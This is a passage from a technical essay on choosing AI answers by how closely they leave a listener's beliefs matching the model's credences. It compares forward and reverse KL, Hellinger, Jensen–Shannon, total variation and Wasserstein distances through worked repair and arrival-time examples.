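For belief matching, the more important limitations are in the candidate answers and the listener model. The precise alternatives include only exact numbers and intervals. Égré and Spector leave out statements of probability because they are cumbersome, and suggest that a full account should include them with a penalty. An AI could state the probabilities in the speaker's column of the table, which would score zero if the listener accepted them. The result also requires a listener who still gives 1 and 7 some probability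 after hearing "around 4". Égré and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave much narrower ranges for such phrases than the model assumes. They reply that people may have left out numbers they considered merely improbable. If people do exclude those numbers, "around 4" also scores infinity.

The example also depends heavily on the infinite penalty. The next table adds a 1% chance that the listener lapses and returns to equal credences in all nine numbers.

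| Answer | Forward KL, no lapse | Forward KL, 1% lapse |
|---|---|---|
| "Exactly 4" | infinite | 1.398 |
| "Between 3 and 5" | infinite | 0.277 |
| "Between 2 and 6" | infinite | 0.661 |
| "Between 1 and 7" | 0.890 | 0.892 |
| "Around 4" | 0.653 | 0.657 |
| No answer | 1.141 | 1.141 |

The winner is now "between 3 and 5", although the speaker thinks it has a 4% chance of being false. Its score rises by about 0.09 nats each time the lapse probability shrinks by a factor of ten. "Around 4" wins again only when the lapse probability is below about one in 1.4 million. Nobody could measure a probability that small in a survey, so a designer who sets it at one in a thousand or one in ten million is deciding how much risk of a false statement to accept.

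The case for vague words still holds, because the speaker's belief here is unusually concentrated. Égré and colleagues also use a more spread-out belief, distributed like the number of heads in eight coin tosses. With the same 1% lapse and equal prior credences, "around 4" then scores 0.127, and the best interval, "between 2 and 6", scores 0.215.

### The uniqueness argument

So far, the case for forward KL has been that it measures something sensible. Leike and Enßlin (2016), in *Optimal Belief Approximation*, make the stronger claim that no other ranking meets two basic requirements. They imagine someone who believes $p$ but can communicate only some approximation $q$ from a limited set. When the truth comes out, the person suffers a penalty for how "embarrassing" the approximation was, and they choose the $q$ with the lowest penalty on average, according to $p$. The requirements are:

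- **Locality.** The penalty depends only on the probability that $q$ gave to what actually happened.
- **Properness.** As before, communicating $p$ itself must be best whenever it is possible.

In belief matching, $p$ is the model's credences $m$, and $q$ is the listener's posterior. Write $f(q(x))$ for the penalty if $x$ happens. The average penalty is $\sum_x p(x)\,f(q(x))$, and the probabilities in $q$ must add up to 1. At the best $q$, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't reduce the average, so $p(x)\,f'(q(x))$ must be the same for every outcome. Properness puts the best $q$ at $p$, which means that

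$$p(x)\,f'(p(x)) = -C$$

for every outcome, where $C$ is a constant. With three or more outcomes, any two probabilities can each occur in a belief alongside the same small third probability, so the constant must be the same for all of them. The slope of the penalty at any probability $z$ is therefore $-C/z$, and the only function with that slope is

$$f(z) = -C\ln z + B$$

where $B$ is another constant. Apart from the constants, which do not affect the ranking, the penalty is the listener's surprisal, and its average ranks answers exactly as forward KL does. A third requirement, that communicating $p$ itself should cost nothing, turns the average into the KL formula. Enßlin and colleagues later describe that requirement as largely aesthetic. Leike and Enßlin trace the proof to a paper that Bernardo published in 1979.

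The step involving a third outcome matters for the machine part, which has only two. With two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so locality excludes very little. For example, the squared penalty $(1-z)^2$ is local and proper for two outcomes. It penalises "probably" by 0.0100 more than the exact belief and "almost certainly" by only 0.0049 more, so it selects "almost certainly", whereas forward KL selects "probably". Leike and Enßlin exclude such penalties with a further assumption. They measure each probability relative to a reference weight for the outcome, and they require the true belief to rank best whatever those weights are. Their reason is that a score shouldn't change when someone divides one outcome into two, such as "unsound" into "cracked" and "worn". That is plausible, but the choice between the two sentences depends on this added assumption.

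The penalty must also depend only on the listener's credences. Enßlin and colleagues let it depend on the sender's credence in the outcome too, and argue that the result still holds if the penalty is smooth enough. Smoothness doesn't seem to be sufficient. Adding $\left(\ln\frac{m(x)}{l(x)}\right)^2$ to each outcome's penalty keeps it smooth, local and proper, and the average penalty for the true belief stays at zero, but the average penalty is no longer forward KL. The 2016 version of the argument avoids this problem.

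A critic would most likely reject locality. Suppose seven guests came, and two hosts had each given that number a probability of 0.01. One expected six guests and the other expected none. Under locality, both get the same penalty, although only the second would have no food ready. Some other proper scores give credit for near misses, and they can rank answers differently from forward KL. Locality makes more sense when the outcomes are unordered, like the possible causes of a noise.

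Leike and Enßlin also discuss a rival derivation by Tseng and Caticha, which arrives at reverse KL by requiring two successive approximations to give the same result as a single combined one. Leike and Enßlin reject this requirement because ordinary rounding doesn't meet it. Rounding 1.49 to one decimal gives 1.5, which then rounds to 2, but rounding 1.49 directly to a whole number gives 1. The requirement has little appeal for a single answer to one person, though it might have more if people were going to summarise the answer and pass it on.

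### Matching a bell curve

Forward KL has a simple solution when the listener can hold only a Gaussian belief, the familiar bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $v$. The listener's average surprisal, by the model's credences, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi v) + \frac{V + (M-\mu)^2}{2v}$$

where $M$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the model's belief. Whatever $v$ is, the best $\mu$ is $M$, because that removes the squared term. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero then gives $v = V$. The best bell curve has the same mean and variance as the model's belief, a result known as moment matching.

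Forward KL works well when the model's belief has a single peak. Leike and Enßlin give an example with two peaks, at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 and the variance is $1 + 3^2 = 10$, so the best single curve is centred between the peaks and has a standard deviation of about 3.2.

For example, a model might treat a mechanic as equally likely to arrive at about nine in the morning or about three in the afternoon, with a standard deviation of one hour around each time. The matched listener then expects the mechanic at noon, give or take three hours. This listener gives a 25% probability to an arrival between eleven and one, while the model gives it 2%. The listener hasn't ruled out any plausible arrival time, but expects the mechanic at a time the model treats as very unlikely.

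In such cases, Leike and Enßlin advise reconsidering the set of approximations, since a single peak matches two peaks poorly under any formula. A system that chooses sentences would do this by adding the candidate "around nine or around three".

### When an answer covers too much

The same thing happens with unordered outcomes. In the noisy machine example, the corrected credences are 0.593 for the bearing, 0.278 for the belt, 0.111 for the gearbox and 0.019 for the motor. The owner starts with equal credence in all four, and the lapse probability is 1%.

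| Answer | Forward KL |
|---|---|
| "It is the bearing" | 1.461 |
| "It is the bearing or the belt" | 0.400 |
| "It is the bearing, the belt or the gearbox" | 0.208 |
| No answer | 0.402 |

The winning answer is accurate, but it excludes only the motor, which the model considers very unlikely anyway. An owner deciding which part to inspect first learns almost nothing from it. A low value on the measure of belief change in *Conversational Implicatures* is a useful warning that a winning answer is uninformative. Ignoring the lapse, this answer moves the owner's beliefs by only 0.29 nats, compared with 1.39 for "it is the bearing".

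Under forward KL, the system chooses the vague list here because every more useful candidate leaves the owner almost certain that a real possibility is false. The system needs a sentence that ranks the parts by likelihood without ruling any out. If "it is most likely the bearing, and failing that probably the belt" left the owner with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, it would score 0.015 and be chosen by a wide margin.

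## Reverse KL: penalising what the listener wrongly believes

For the noisy machine, the best answer under forward KL was a list of the three most likely parts. Reverse KL averages over the listener's credences instead of the model's, and the best answer under it is a shorter list. The table uses the same credences as before (0.593 for the bearing, 0.278 for the belt, 0.111 for the gearbox and 0.019 for the motor) and the same 1% lapse probability.

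| Answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| "It is the bearing" | 1.461 | 0.486 |
| "It is the bearing or the belt" | 0.400 | 0.188 |
| "It is the bearing, the belt or the gearbox" | 0.208 | 0.227 |
| No answer | 0.402 | 0.611 |
| "It is most likely the bearing, and failing that probably the belt" | 0.015 | 0.020 |

The ranked sentence in the last row scores best under both forward and reverse KL. Without it, reverse KL selects "the bearing or the belt". From that answer, the owner would know where to start but would almost dismiss the gearbox, which the model gives an 11% probability.

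### Surprisal minus entropy

Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference splits reverse KL into two parts:

$$D(l_a\,\|\,m) = -\sum_x l_a(x)\log m(x) \;-\; H(l_a)$$

The first part is the model's surprisal averaged over the listener's beliefs. The second, $H(l_a) = -\sum_x l_a(x)\log l_a(x)$, is the listener's entropy, the surprisal they expect given their own credences. The table shows both for the machine part that the model thinks is sound with credence 0.9. The first row adds an answer that convinces the owner completely. The scores come from unrounded figures.

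| Answer | Owner's credence that the part is sound | Model's average surprisal | Owner's entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is definitely sound" | 1.00 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| "It is almost certainly sound" | 0.97 | 0.171 | 0.135 | 0.037 |
| "It is probably sound" | 0.80 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| No answer | 0.50 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |

On its own, the first part would always favour making the listener certain of the outcome to which the model gives the highest probability, because the model's surprisal is lowest there. The entropy term counteracts this by favouring answers that leave the listener less certain. The two terms balance exactly when the listener's credence equals the model's 0.9.

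### What the listener ignores and what the listener imagines

If the listener gives an outcome zero probability, its term in the sum is zero, however high a probability the model gives it, because $l \log l$ shrinks to zero as $l$ does. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, which generate images, concludes from this that a system can collapse onto one possibility "without penalty".

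That is a little too strong. Credences add up to 1, so a listener who ignores one outcome must believe too much in the others, which raises their terms in the reverse KL. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives the exact penalty when the model's distribution is a mixture of separate components and the imitation may copy only one. Wherever component $j$ has any probability, the imitation's probability is $1/\pi_j$ times the model's, where $\pi_j$ is the component's weight in the mixture. The logarithm of that ratio is the same everywhere, so the reverse KL is $-\log \pi_j$, which is smallest for the component with the largest weight.

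The same calculation works for a listener who rules out several outcomes. If the model's total credence in those outcomes is $r$, and the listener keeps the model's proportions among the rest, the score is $-\log(1-r)$. Any other proportions raise it. The score is therefore at least 0.020 nats when the listener rules out 2%, 0.105 for 10%, and 0.693 for half. A low reverse score guarantees that the outcomes the listener has ruled out have little total probability under the model, although a small probability may still matter a great deal.

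Reverse KL can penalise the opposite mistake much more heavily. Suppose an answer leaves the listener with 10% credence in an outcome the model thinks unlikely, and the listener's other credences are in proportion to the model's. The reverse KL is 0.084 if the model gives that outcome 2%, 0.596 if it gives it 0.01%, and 1.056 if it gives it one in a million. It is infinite if the model gives the outcome zero probability.

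Reverse KL needs a model that never rules anything out completely, whereas forward KL needed this of the listener. If a listener has even a small lapse probability, every answer leaves them some credence in everything they thought possible beforehand. A single zero among the model's credences could then make every answer score infinity, leaving designers unable to rank the answers.

### A rare failure

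Suppose a repair can have two ordinary results, A and B, or end in a rare failure. The model gives 49% to A, 49% to B and 2% to the failure. The system can say "A or B", which leaves the listener at 50%, 50% and 0%, or "A or B, though something else could happen", which leaves the listener at 45%, 45% and 10%.

For "A or B", the reverse KL is

$$2 \times 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.49} + 0 = 0.020$$

and for the answer with the warning it is

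$$2 \times 0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.49} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.02} = -0.077 + 0.161 = 0.084$$

Minimising reverse KL selects "A or B", which leaves out the warning. Forward KL is infinite for that answer and 0.051 for the one with the warning, so minimising it keeps the warning.

Reverse KL rejects this warning because it leaves the listener's credence in the failure five times as high as the model's. It would choose the warning if that credence were between 0 and about 5.4%. A numerical warning, "there is a 2% chance of something else", would score zero if the listener accepted the figure. But listeners often read vague words as much higher probabilities. In the surveys described earlier, the average reading of "possible" was about 37%, and at that level the original warning would score 0.80. A system that uses reverse KL should therefore have numerical warnings among its candidates.

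Forward KL favours warnings less reliably than the infinite score suggests. The next table adds a 1% chance that the listener lapses and returns to equal credences in all three outcomes.

| Answer | Forward KL, no lapse | Forward KL, 1% lapse | Reverse KL, no lapse | Reverse KL, 1% lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A or B" | infinite | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| "A or B, though something else could happen" | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.088 |

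With the lapse included, forward KL also favours the answer without the warning, unless the lapse probability is below about one in 600. So the choice between forward and reverse KL matters here only if the listener believes "A or B" almost completely.

Neither formula accounts for how severe the failure would be. Designers can include severity by using the repaired weights from the section on outcomes. With no lapse, reverse KL switches to the warning when the failure has about 20 times the weight of A or B. At a weight of 50, "A or B" scores 0.703 and the warning scores 0.259. If a rare outcome is dangerous, setting its weight deliberately is safer than relying on the direction of the divergence.

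### One curve and two peaks

Researchers usually describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering". A mode is a peak of a distribution, and mass is another word for probability. Aboulalaâ (2026) also calls them "exclusive" and "inclusive", respectively, in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

The standard example is fitting one bell curve to a distribution with two equal peaks. Forward KL matches the mean and variance, so its best curve sits between the peaks. Reverse KL has two local minima, one near each peak, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues show in *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025).

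The earlier mechanic, who might come at about nine or about three, fits this picture.

| Owner's belief about the arrival | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Noon, with a standard deviation of 3.2 hours | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Nine, with a standard deviation of 1 hour | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Noon scores better under forward KL, while expecting the mechanic at nine scores better under reverse KL. That expectation is sensible but incomplete, and an owner who holds it will go out after lunch and miss the mechanic half the time. Its score is 0.69, or $-\ln 0.5$, because it leaves out half the probability. "Around three" scores the same, so reverse KL doesn't favour either. If the model gave nine twice the probability of three, the scores would be about 0.41 for nine and 1.10 for three.

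### When the labels apply

The contrast disappears if the system can say "around nine or around three" and the owner then holds a belief with both peaks. The labels apply only when no available answer would make the listener's beliefs match the model's own distribution. *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2021) gives the same condition, saying that reverse KL produces too narrow an approximation unless the available approximations include the target.

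Recent work on training language models is consistent with this. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model being trained is likely to collapse onto a few outputs when it cannot reach the ideal distribution, though the paper calls this a qualitative prediction. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the two directions of KL divergence are equivalent only if the model has enough capacity and training finds the exact optimum. In belief matching, the list of candidate answers corresponds to capacity, and the system can easily find the optimum by scoring every candidate on a short list.

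The labels "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking" also depend on which distribution is free to change. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) uses both directions of KL to train two distributions towards each other. Both directions are mass-covering there, because each term adjusts the distribution in the second position. In belief matching, the model's credences stay fixed and the answer changes the listener's, so the usual labels hold. If training instead adjusted the model's credences to fit the listener's, the labels would swap.

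Even when no answer conveys the model's exact beliefs, the two directions of KL nearly agree for answers that bring the listener's credence in every outcome proportionally close to the model's. If the owner's credence is 0.89 and the model's is 0.90, both directions give about 0.0005. The answer "A or B" leaves each of the listener's credences within two percentage points of the model's, but it lowers the credence in the failure from 2% to zero, so reverse KL is 0.020 and forward KL is infinite.

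### Reverse KL does not always sharpen

The term "mode-seeking" suggests that reverse KL always leaves the listener more certain than the model. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) tested the equivalent claim for distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model's next-token probabilities. In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, they compared the student's entropy with the teacher's.

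Zucchet and Linderman began with a very small artificial student that had to learn a separate distribution over 64 tokens for each of many contexts. It used the same weights for every context, so with too many contexts it could not reproduce every distribution. Training with forward KL always left the student less certain than the teacher. At the end of training, the student's average entropy exceeded the teacher's by exactly the remaining forward KL. They prove that this equality holds for any student with the usual kind of output layer.

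Reverse KL made the student more certain than the teacher, unless there were too many contexts or the teacher spread its probability over too many tokens. In those cases, the student became less certain than the teacher with reverse KL too. The reason lies in the surprisal and entropy terms. If the teacher gives all tokens almost equal probability, its surprisal is much the same whatever the student predicts, so the entropy term dominates and pushes the student towards uncertainty.

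For their experiments with real language models, they trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to imitate three larger ones on mathematics problems. On average, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and with practice texts from either the teacher or the student. The source of the texts affected entropy only a third to a half as much as the choice of divergence did. They ran each combination only once.

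They also tried self-distillation, where the teacher is the student with extra feedback on the task. Here reverse KL made the entropy collapse, because each loss of uncertainty carried over to the next teacher. Belief matching could get into the same loop if designers trained a model on the score and kept taking the target credences from that model.

The exact result for forward KL does not carry over to choosing sentences. For the machine part, the model's entropy is 0.325 and the winning forward score is 0.037, so by that result the owner's entropy would be 0.362, but "It is probably sound" leaves it at 0.500. The proof depends on being able to make all the student's predictions slightly sharper or flatter, which a short list of sentences doesn't allow. The student also has to compromise between contexts, whereas a belief-matching system can choose each answer separately.

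The reason for the reversal does carry over, because it comes from the formula. Suppose the model gives 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22 to the four possible causes of a noise. With no lapse, "it is the bearing or the belt" has a reverse KL of 0.617. "It could equally be any of the four" has a reverse KL of only 0.004, so it is chosen, although it leaves the owner slightly less certain than the model.

### Arguments for and against this direction

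Reverse KL is good at protecting the listener from alarming or absurd beliefs. Suppose the model assigns a gas leak a probability of one in a million, and an answer leaves the owner thinking the probability is 10%. The reverse KL is 1.056, but the forward KL is only 0.105, and the forward KL would be almost the same if the model's probability were one in a billion. Forward KL penalises the false belief only for taking probability away from real possibilities. An owner who evacuates the building because of that belief might reasonably want a larger penalty.

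Aboulalaâ makes a similar point about language models. Their initial training minimises forward KL, which requires them to give some probability to every text in the training data but does not directly penalise them for giving probability to other texts. He links this to hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) also says that mass-covering can lead to hallucinations, but it cites findings that the best divergence depends on the task.

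Reverse KL also allows plain, short answers without the lapse assumption that forward KL needs. If the model is 99.9% sure that all four bearings are sound, "all are sound" has a reverse KL of 0.001, while "some are sound" scores 2.76 with a literal listener.

Work on generative models offers some further support for reverse KL, but less than it seems to. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) reports a suggestion that reverse KL is more useful when good samples matter more than coverage, and *KDFP* (2026) repeats the usual claim that student models trained with it may lack diversity but can be specific and accurate. An image generator that draws only one breed of dog can still draw good dogs. But a listener has to be ready for whatever happens, and one who considers only one of two equally likely arrival times has a specific belief that is wrong half the time.

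The main case against reverse KL is that it averages over the listener's credences, though the model usually has better evidence, and that it gives a danger less weight the more completely the listener ignores it. Forward KL avoids both problems because it ranks answers by the listener's expected forecasting score.

The protection against absurd beliefs also depends on very small probabilities that designers can hardly measure. The add-one correction, for example, gave the motor a credence of 1.9%, even though the model might almost never blame it. An owner who then gives the motor 10% adds only about 0.09 nats to the score, instead of the 1.06 that a credence of one in a million would produce. Forward KL has the corresponding weakness on the listener's side, because it depends on how much doubt the listener keeps after a flat statement. Designers who can measure one of these small probabilities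 much better than the other have a practical reason to choose the KL direction that relies on it.

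## Choosing a divergence: when each one hedges and when it commits

Every disagreement so far between forward and reverse KL has arisen because no candidate answer would leave the listener with exactly the model's credences. Such an answer would score zero and win under every divergence, so designers wouldn't need to choose between divergences.

### When an exact match is possible

Beliefs are easiest to match exactly on a single yes-or-no question, because one number describes the whole belief. The system can state that number, as in "there is a 90% chance that it is sound", and the listener's belief will match exactly if they adopt it.

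With more possible outcomes, the system has to give many more percentages to state its beliefs in full. It needs three for four possible causes of a noise, and can need 1,023 for the combined answers to ten yes-or-no questions. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, treat an ordinary guess, such as "Germany will win the World Cup", as a compressed version of the speaker's beliefs. Speakers lack the time or the concepts to express those beliefs completely, so they choose from a limited set of options.

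Rounding can also prevent a listener's belief from matching the model's. Suppose the model's credence that the part is sound is 0.97, and the owner rounds every percentage to the nearest ten. Hearing "97%" then leaves the owner certain that the part is sound, which makes the forward KL infinite. Forward KL therefore selects "90%", with a score of 0.037, although the model's credence is higher. Reverse KL selects "97%", which scores 0.030, compared with 0.053 for "90%".

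The divergences often agree even without an exact match. In an example from Quillien and colleagues, a speaker gives Germany a 45% chance of winning, France 40%, Brazil 10% and Italy 5%. The listener takes each team the speaker names to be several times as likely as each team left out. The table uses a factor of four.

| Guess | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Germany or France" | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
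| "Germany, France or Brazil" | 0.142 | 0.181 | 0.073 |
| "Germany" | 0.216 | 0.190 | 0.091 |
| "Any of the four" | 0.280 | 0.367 | 0.125 |
| "Germany or Italy" | 0.504 | 0.646 | 0.215 |

All three columns rank the guesses the same way. "Germany or Italy" comes last, although it is more likely to be true than "Germany", because it suggests that Italy is as likely as Germany. Quillien and colleagues also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, defined below, and found that their model's predictions hardly changed.

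Forward and reverse KL agree here only because the listener rules nothing out. If the listener gave zero probability to the teams a guess doesn't name, forward KL would select "any of the four", the only guess in the table with a finite score, while reverse KL would still select "Germany or France".

People differ in how they judge guesses. Quillien and colleagues asked 77 people to rate guesses about the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. About half simply gave higher ratings to guesses that were more likely to be true, which puts a guess that names every colour at the top. The compression model best fitted the ratings of about two-thirds of the others.

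### When to stop saying "I don't know"

The divergences differ most clearly when the system has only two options. Suppose it can say "I don't know", which leaves the listener at 0.5, or make a claim that leaves the listener at some higher credence $c$. The model's own credence in the claim is $p$. "I don't know" scores better if $p$ is only slightly above 0.5, and the claim scores better if $p$ is close to $c$. The switching point is the value of $p$ at which the two scores are equal.

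Under forward KL, only the listener's average surprisal depends on the answer. It is $\ln 2$ after "I don't know" and $-p\ln c-(1-p)\ln(1-c)$ after the claim. Setting the two equal and solving for $p$ gives

$$p_{\text{forward}} = \frac{-\ln\big(2(1-c)\big)}{\ln\frac{c}{1-c}}$$

Under reverse KL, the same step gives the model's odds at the switch:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \exp\left(\frac{\ln 2 - H(c)}{c-\frac12}\right)$$

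where $H(c)$ is the entropy of a listener at $c$. Squared error adds up the squared differences between the two sets of credences, so the claim wins as soon as $p$ is nearer to $c$ than to 0.5:

$$p_{\text{squared}} = \frac{c+\frac12}{2}$$

| The claim leaves the listener at | Forward KL switches at | Reverse KL switches at | Squared error switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 65.0% |
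| 90% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| 95% | 78.2% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| 99% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

In every row, the model makes the claim at a lower credence under reverse KL than under forward KL, as reverse KL's reputation suggests, and at a lower credence still under squared error. The differences are small for a mild claim and large for one that the listener will believe completely. Under forward KL, the model makes such a claim only if it is certain, but under squared error it would do so at a credence of 0.76, which implies about a one in four chance that the claim is false.

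The order comes from how each formula scores overconfidence. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) proves that when two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the logarithmic score, which ranks answers as forward KL does, gives a better score to the more uncertain forecast. The Brier score, which is squared error applied to forecasts, scores the two equally. Suppose the model's credence is 0.90 and two answers leave the listener at 0.85 and 0.95. Forward KL scores them 0.011 and 0.021, reverse KL scores them 0.012 and 0.017, and squared error gives both 0.005. Reverse KL therefore also penalises the answer that leaves the listener overconfident more, but by a smaller margin than forward KL.

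Some proper scores, such as the spherical score, favor confident forecasts instead. The spherical score divides the probability the forecaster gave to what happened by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Machete proves that, with two outcomes, it favors the more confident of two forecasts whose errors are equal in size. In the switching problem, a model using this score would make the 95% claim once its own probability reached 69.2%, and the 100% claim once it reached 70.7%.

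*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares the same three scores by how much they reward precision near 0 and 1. The logarithmic score rewards it most and the spherical score least. A rule can be so flat near 0 and 1 that an expert gains little by distinguishing 98% from 99%.

These scores are all proper, so properness doesn't determine how bold a system should be. However, designers can often avoid the question by giving the system another answer to choose from. For example, if a model's credence is 0.77 and the claim would leave the listener at 0.95, forward KL selects "I don't know", which has the lower score (0.154 against 0.189), while reverse KL selects the claim. If the system can also say "probably", and that answer would leave the listener at 0.8, both directions select it, with a score of about 0.003.

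### Other ways to measure the gap

Squared error over any number of outcomes is

$$\sum_x \big(m(x)-l_a(x)\big)^2$$

It can never exceed 2, however wrong the listener is. Total variation uses the sizes of the differences without squaring them:

$$\frac12\sum_x \big|m(x)-l_a(x)\big|$$

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the listener assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. With two outcomes, it ranks answers in the same order as squared error.

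Total variation also limits how far the listener's expectations can be from the model's. If the possible costs of a plan differ by at most £1,000, a total variation of 0.02 means the listener's expected cost is within £20 of the model's.

The Hellinger distance compares square roots of the credences:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_x\left(\sqrt{m(x)}-\sqrt{l_a(x)}\right)^2}$$

It also runs from 0 to 1 in this form. *Deficit Estimates for the Logarithmic Sobolev Inequality* (2018) leaves out the factor $1/\sqrt2$, so its version runs up to $\sqrt2$, and anyone comparing published figures needs to know which version each one uses. Taking square roots gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. A drop from 2% to zero changes the square root by 0.14, while a drop from 50% to 48% changes it by 0.014.

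The Jensen–Shannon divergence starts from the average of the two sets of credences, $q(x)=\frac12\big(m(x)+l_a(x)\big)$, and measures how far each is from it:

$$\frac12 D(m\,\|\,q)+\frac12 D(l_a\,\|\,q)$$

The average gives some probability to every outcome that either the listener or the model does, so neither term can be infinite. The total is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats.

All four measures stay the same if the model and the listener swap places, so there is no direction to choose. This isn't obviously an advantage. Scontras and colleagues defend the asymmetry of forward KL, arguing that the listener should align with the speaker's beliefs, not the other way round.

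The four measures handle rare outcomes differently. In the earlier repair example, the model expects A (49%), B (49%) or a rare failure (2%), and the system can say "A or B" or add a warning. The system adds the warning unless doing so would raise the listener's credence in the failure above a limit, which the last column gives for each measure, assuming no lapse.

| Measure | Largest possible value | The warning wins if it leaves the failure below |
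|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | none | 100% |
| Hellinger distance | 1 | 7.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.693 | 6.7% |
| Reverse KL | none | 5.4% |
| Squared error | 2 | 4.0% |
| Total variation | 1 | 4.0% |

The divergences fall in the same order as in the switching problem. For a claim that leaves the listener at 95%, Hellinger distance switches from hedging to committing at 76.6% and Jensen–Shannon at 76.4%, both between forward and reverse KL. For a claim that leaves the listener certain, they switch at 85.4% and 83.0%. Both therefore favor hedging more than reverse KL does, though less than forward KL, and still permit flat statements.

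An answer that does well under total variation can't do very badly under Hellinger distance, and vice versa. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) includes a proof that each bounds the other. Neither gives an upper bound on KL. For example, the answer "A or B" has a total variation of only 0.02 but an infinite forward KL.

The shortcut of averaging the listener's penalty over outcomes sampled from the model works for squared error and forward KL, but not for total variation. The average total variation from the sampled outcomes is lowest when the listener is certain of the most likely outcome, so a model with a credence of 0.9 would push the listener's credence to 1. Total variation has to be calculated directly from the model's credences instead.

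### Getting a number nearly right

None of the measures so far accounts for how close two outcomes are. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.7 to a mechanic coming on the 10th and 0.3 to the 11th. After hearing one answer, the owner assigns 0.7 to the 10th and 0.3 to the 9th. After hearing another, the owner assigns 0.7 to the 10th and 0.3 to the 20th. Both answers get a total variation of 0.30, a Hellinger distance of 0.55 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.21, and for both the KL divergence is infinite in both directions.

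For dates and quantities, this insensitivity, called locality in the section on forward KL, looks like a defect, although *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) lists it among the desirable properties of the logarithmic score.

The Wasserstein distance corrects it. If the listener's probabilities are piles of earth on a line, one pile per outcome, they can be turned into the model's piles by moving earth along the line. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times how far it travels. In the first answer, 0.3 of the probability moves two days, from the 9th to the 11th, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.6 days. In the second, 0.3 moves nine days, so it is 2.7 days.

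*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) gives an equivalent definition of the Wasserstein distance that is useful for decisions. The distance is the largest difference between the two beliefs in the expected value of any quantity that changes by at most one unit when the outcome changes by one unit. If the cost of a plan changes by at most £20 for each day's change in the outcome, the owner's estimate of its expected cost is off by at most £12 after the first answer and £54 after the second.

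The distance can't exceed the largest distance between any two outcomes on the list, so its maximum varies from list to list. When every pair of outcomes is one unit apart, it equals total variation. For a list such as bearing, belt and gearbox, it therefore adds nothing to total variation unless the designers decide how far apart those outcomes are.

Rare outcomes add to the distance only in proportion to their probability and how far away they lie, so a 2% chance of disaster may add little to it. Very different answers can also give the same distance. If the model assigns equal probability to the mechanic coming at exactly nine and at exactly three, the distance is three hours whether the owner is certain of nine, noon or three.

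Designers can also use the ranked probability score, which applies squared error to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance that the mechanic has come by the 10th. It is proper, so they can average it over sampled outcomes. The two answers about the mechanic score 0.18 and 0.81. Machete cites a study of UK inflation forecasts by Boero and colleagues, who found that this score distinguished individual forecasters better than squared error did and attributed this to its sensitivity to distance.

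### Why a model of "probably" used Hellinger distance

Herbstritt and Franke (2019) had to choose a divergence to model real speakers in *Complex probability expressions & higher-order uncertainty*. In one of their experiments, 89 people looked at some of the balls in an urn of ten and then completed the sentence "The next ball will … be red" with one of five expressions, from "certainly" to "certainly not". Those who had seen six red balls out of eight mostly chose "probably", while those who had seen three out of four divided almost equally between "probably" and "possibly". The proportion of red was the same in both cases, so people were evidently conveying more than a single percentage.

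The model's speaker has a credence for each possible number of red balls in the urn, and the listener takes each expression literally. If "probably" means that more than half the balls are red, a listener who hears it rules out every urn with five or fewer red balls. A speaker who started with equal credence in every number and has seen three red balls out of four still gives those urns a combined credence of 17.5%. Forward KL is then infinite for "probably", so a speaker who chose expressions by forward KL would never say it, although many participants did.

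Herbstritt and Franke chose Hellinger distance because it allows messages that are "true enough". With illustrative meanings for the words, their distances reproduce the pattern in the experiment:

| What the speaker saw | Distance for "possibly" | Distance for "probably" |
|---|---|---|
| Three red balls out of four | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Six red balls out of eight | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The fitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the expressions people chose. In the fitted model, "probably" meant a chance above 55% and "certainly" a chance above 95%. The model was still a little more cautious than the participants.

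This is good evidence against an infinite penalty for a literal listener, but weaker evidence for Hellinger distance, because any measure with a finite maximum would avoid the problem. Forward KL would also choose "probably" over "possibly" after three red balls out of four if the listener's lapse probability were above about 4.7%.

### Matching the divergence to the costlier error

If one candidate answer conveys the model's credences almost exactly, any of these measures will do. Otherwise, the choice of measure should depend on which mistake would hurt the listener more.

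| The costlier error | Example | Suitable measure | What needs care |
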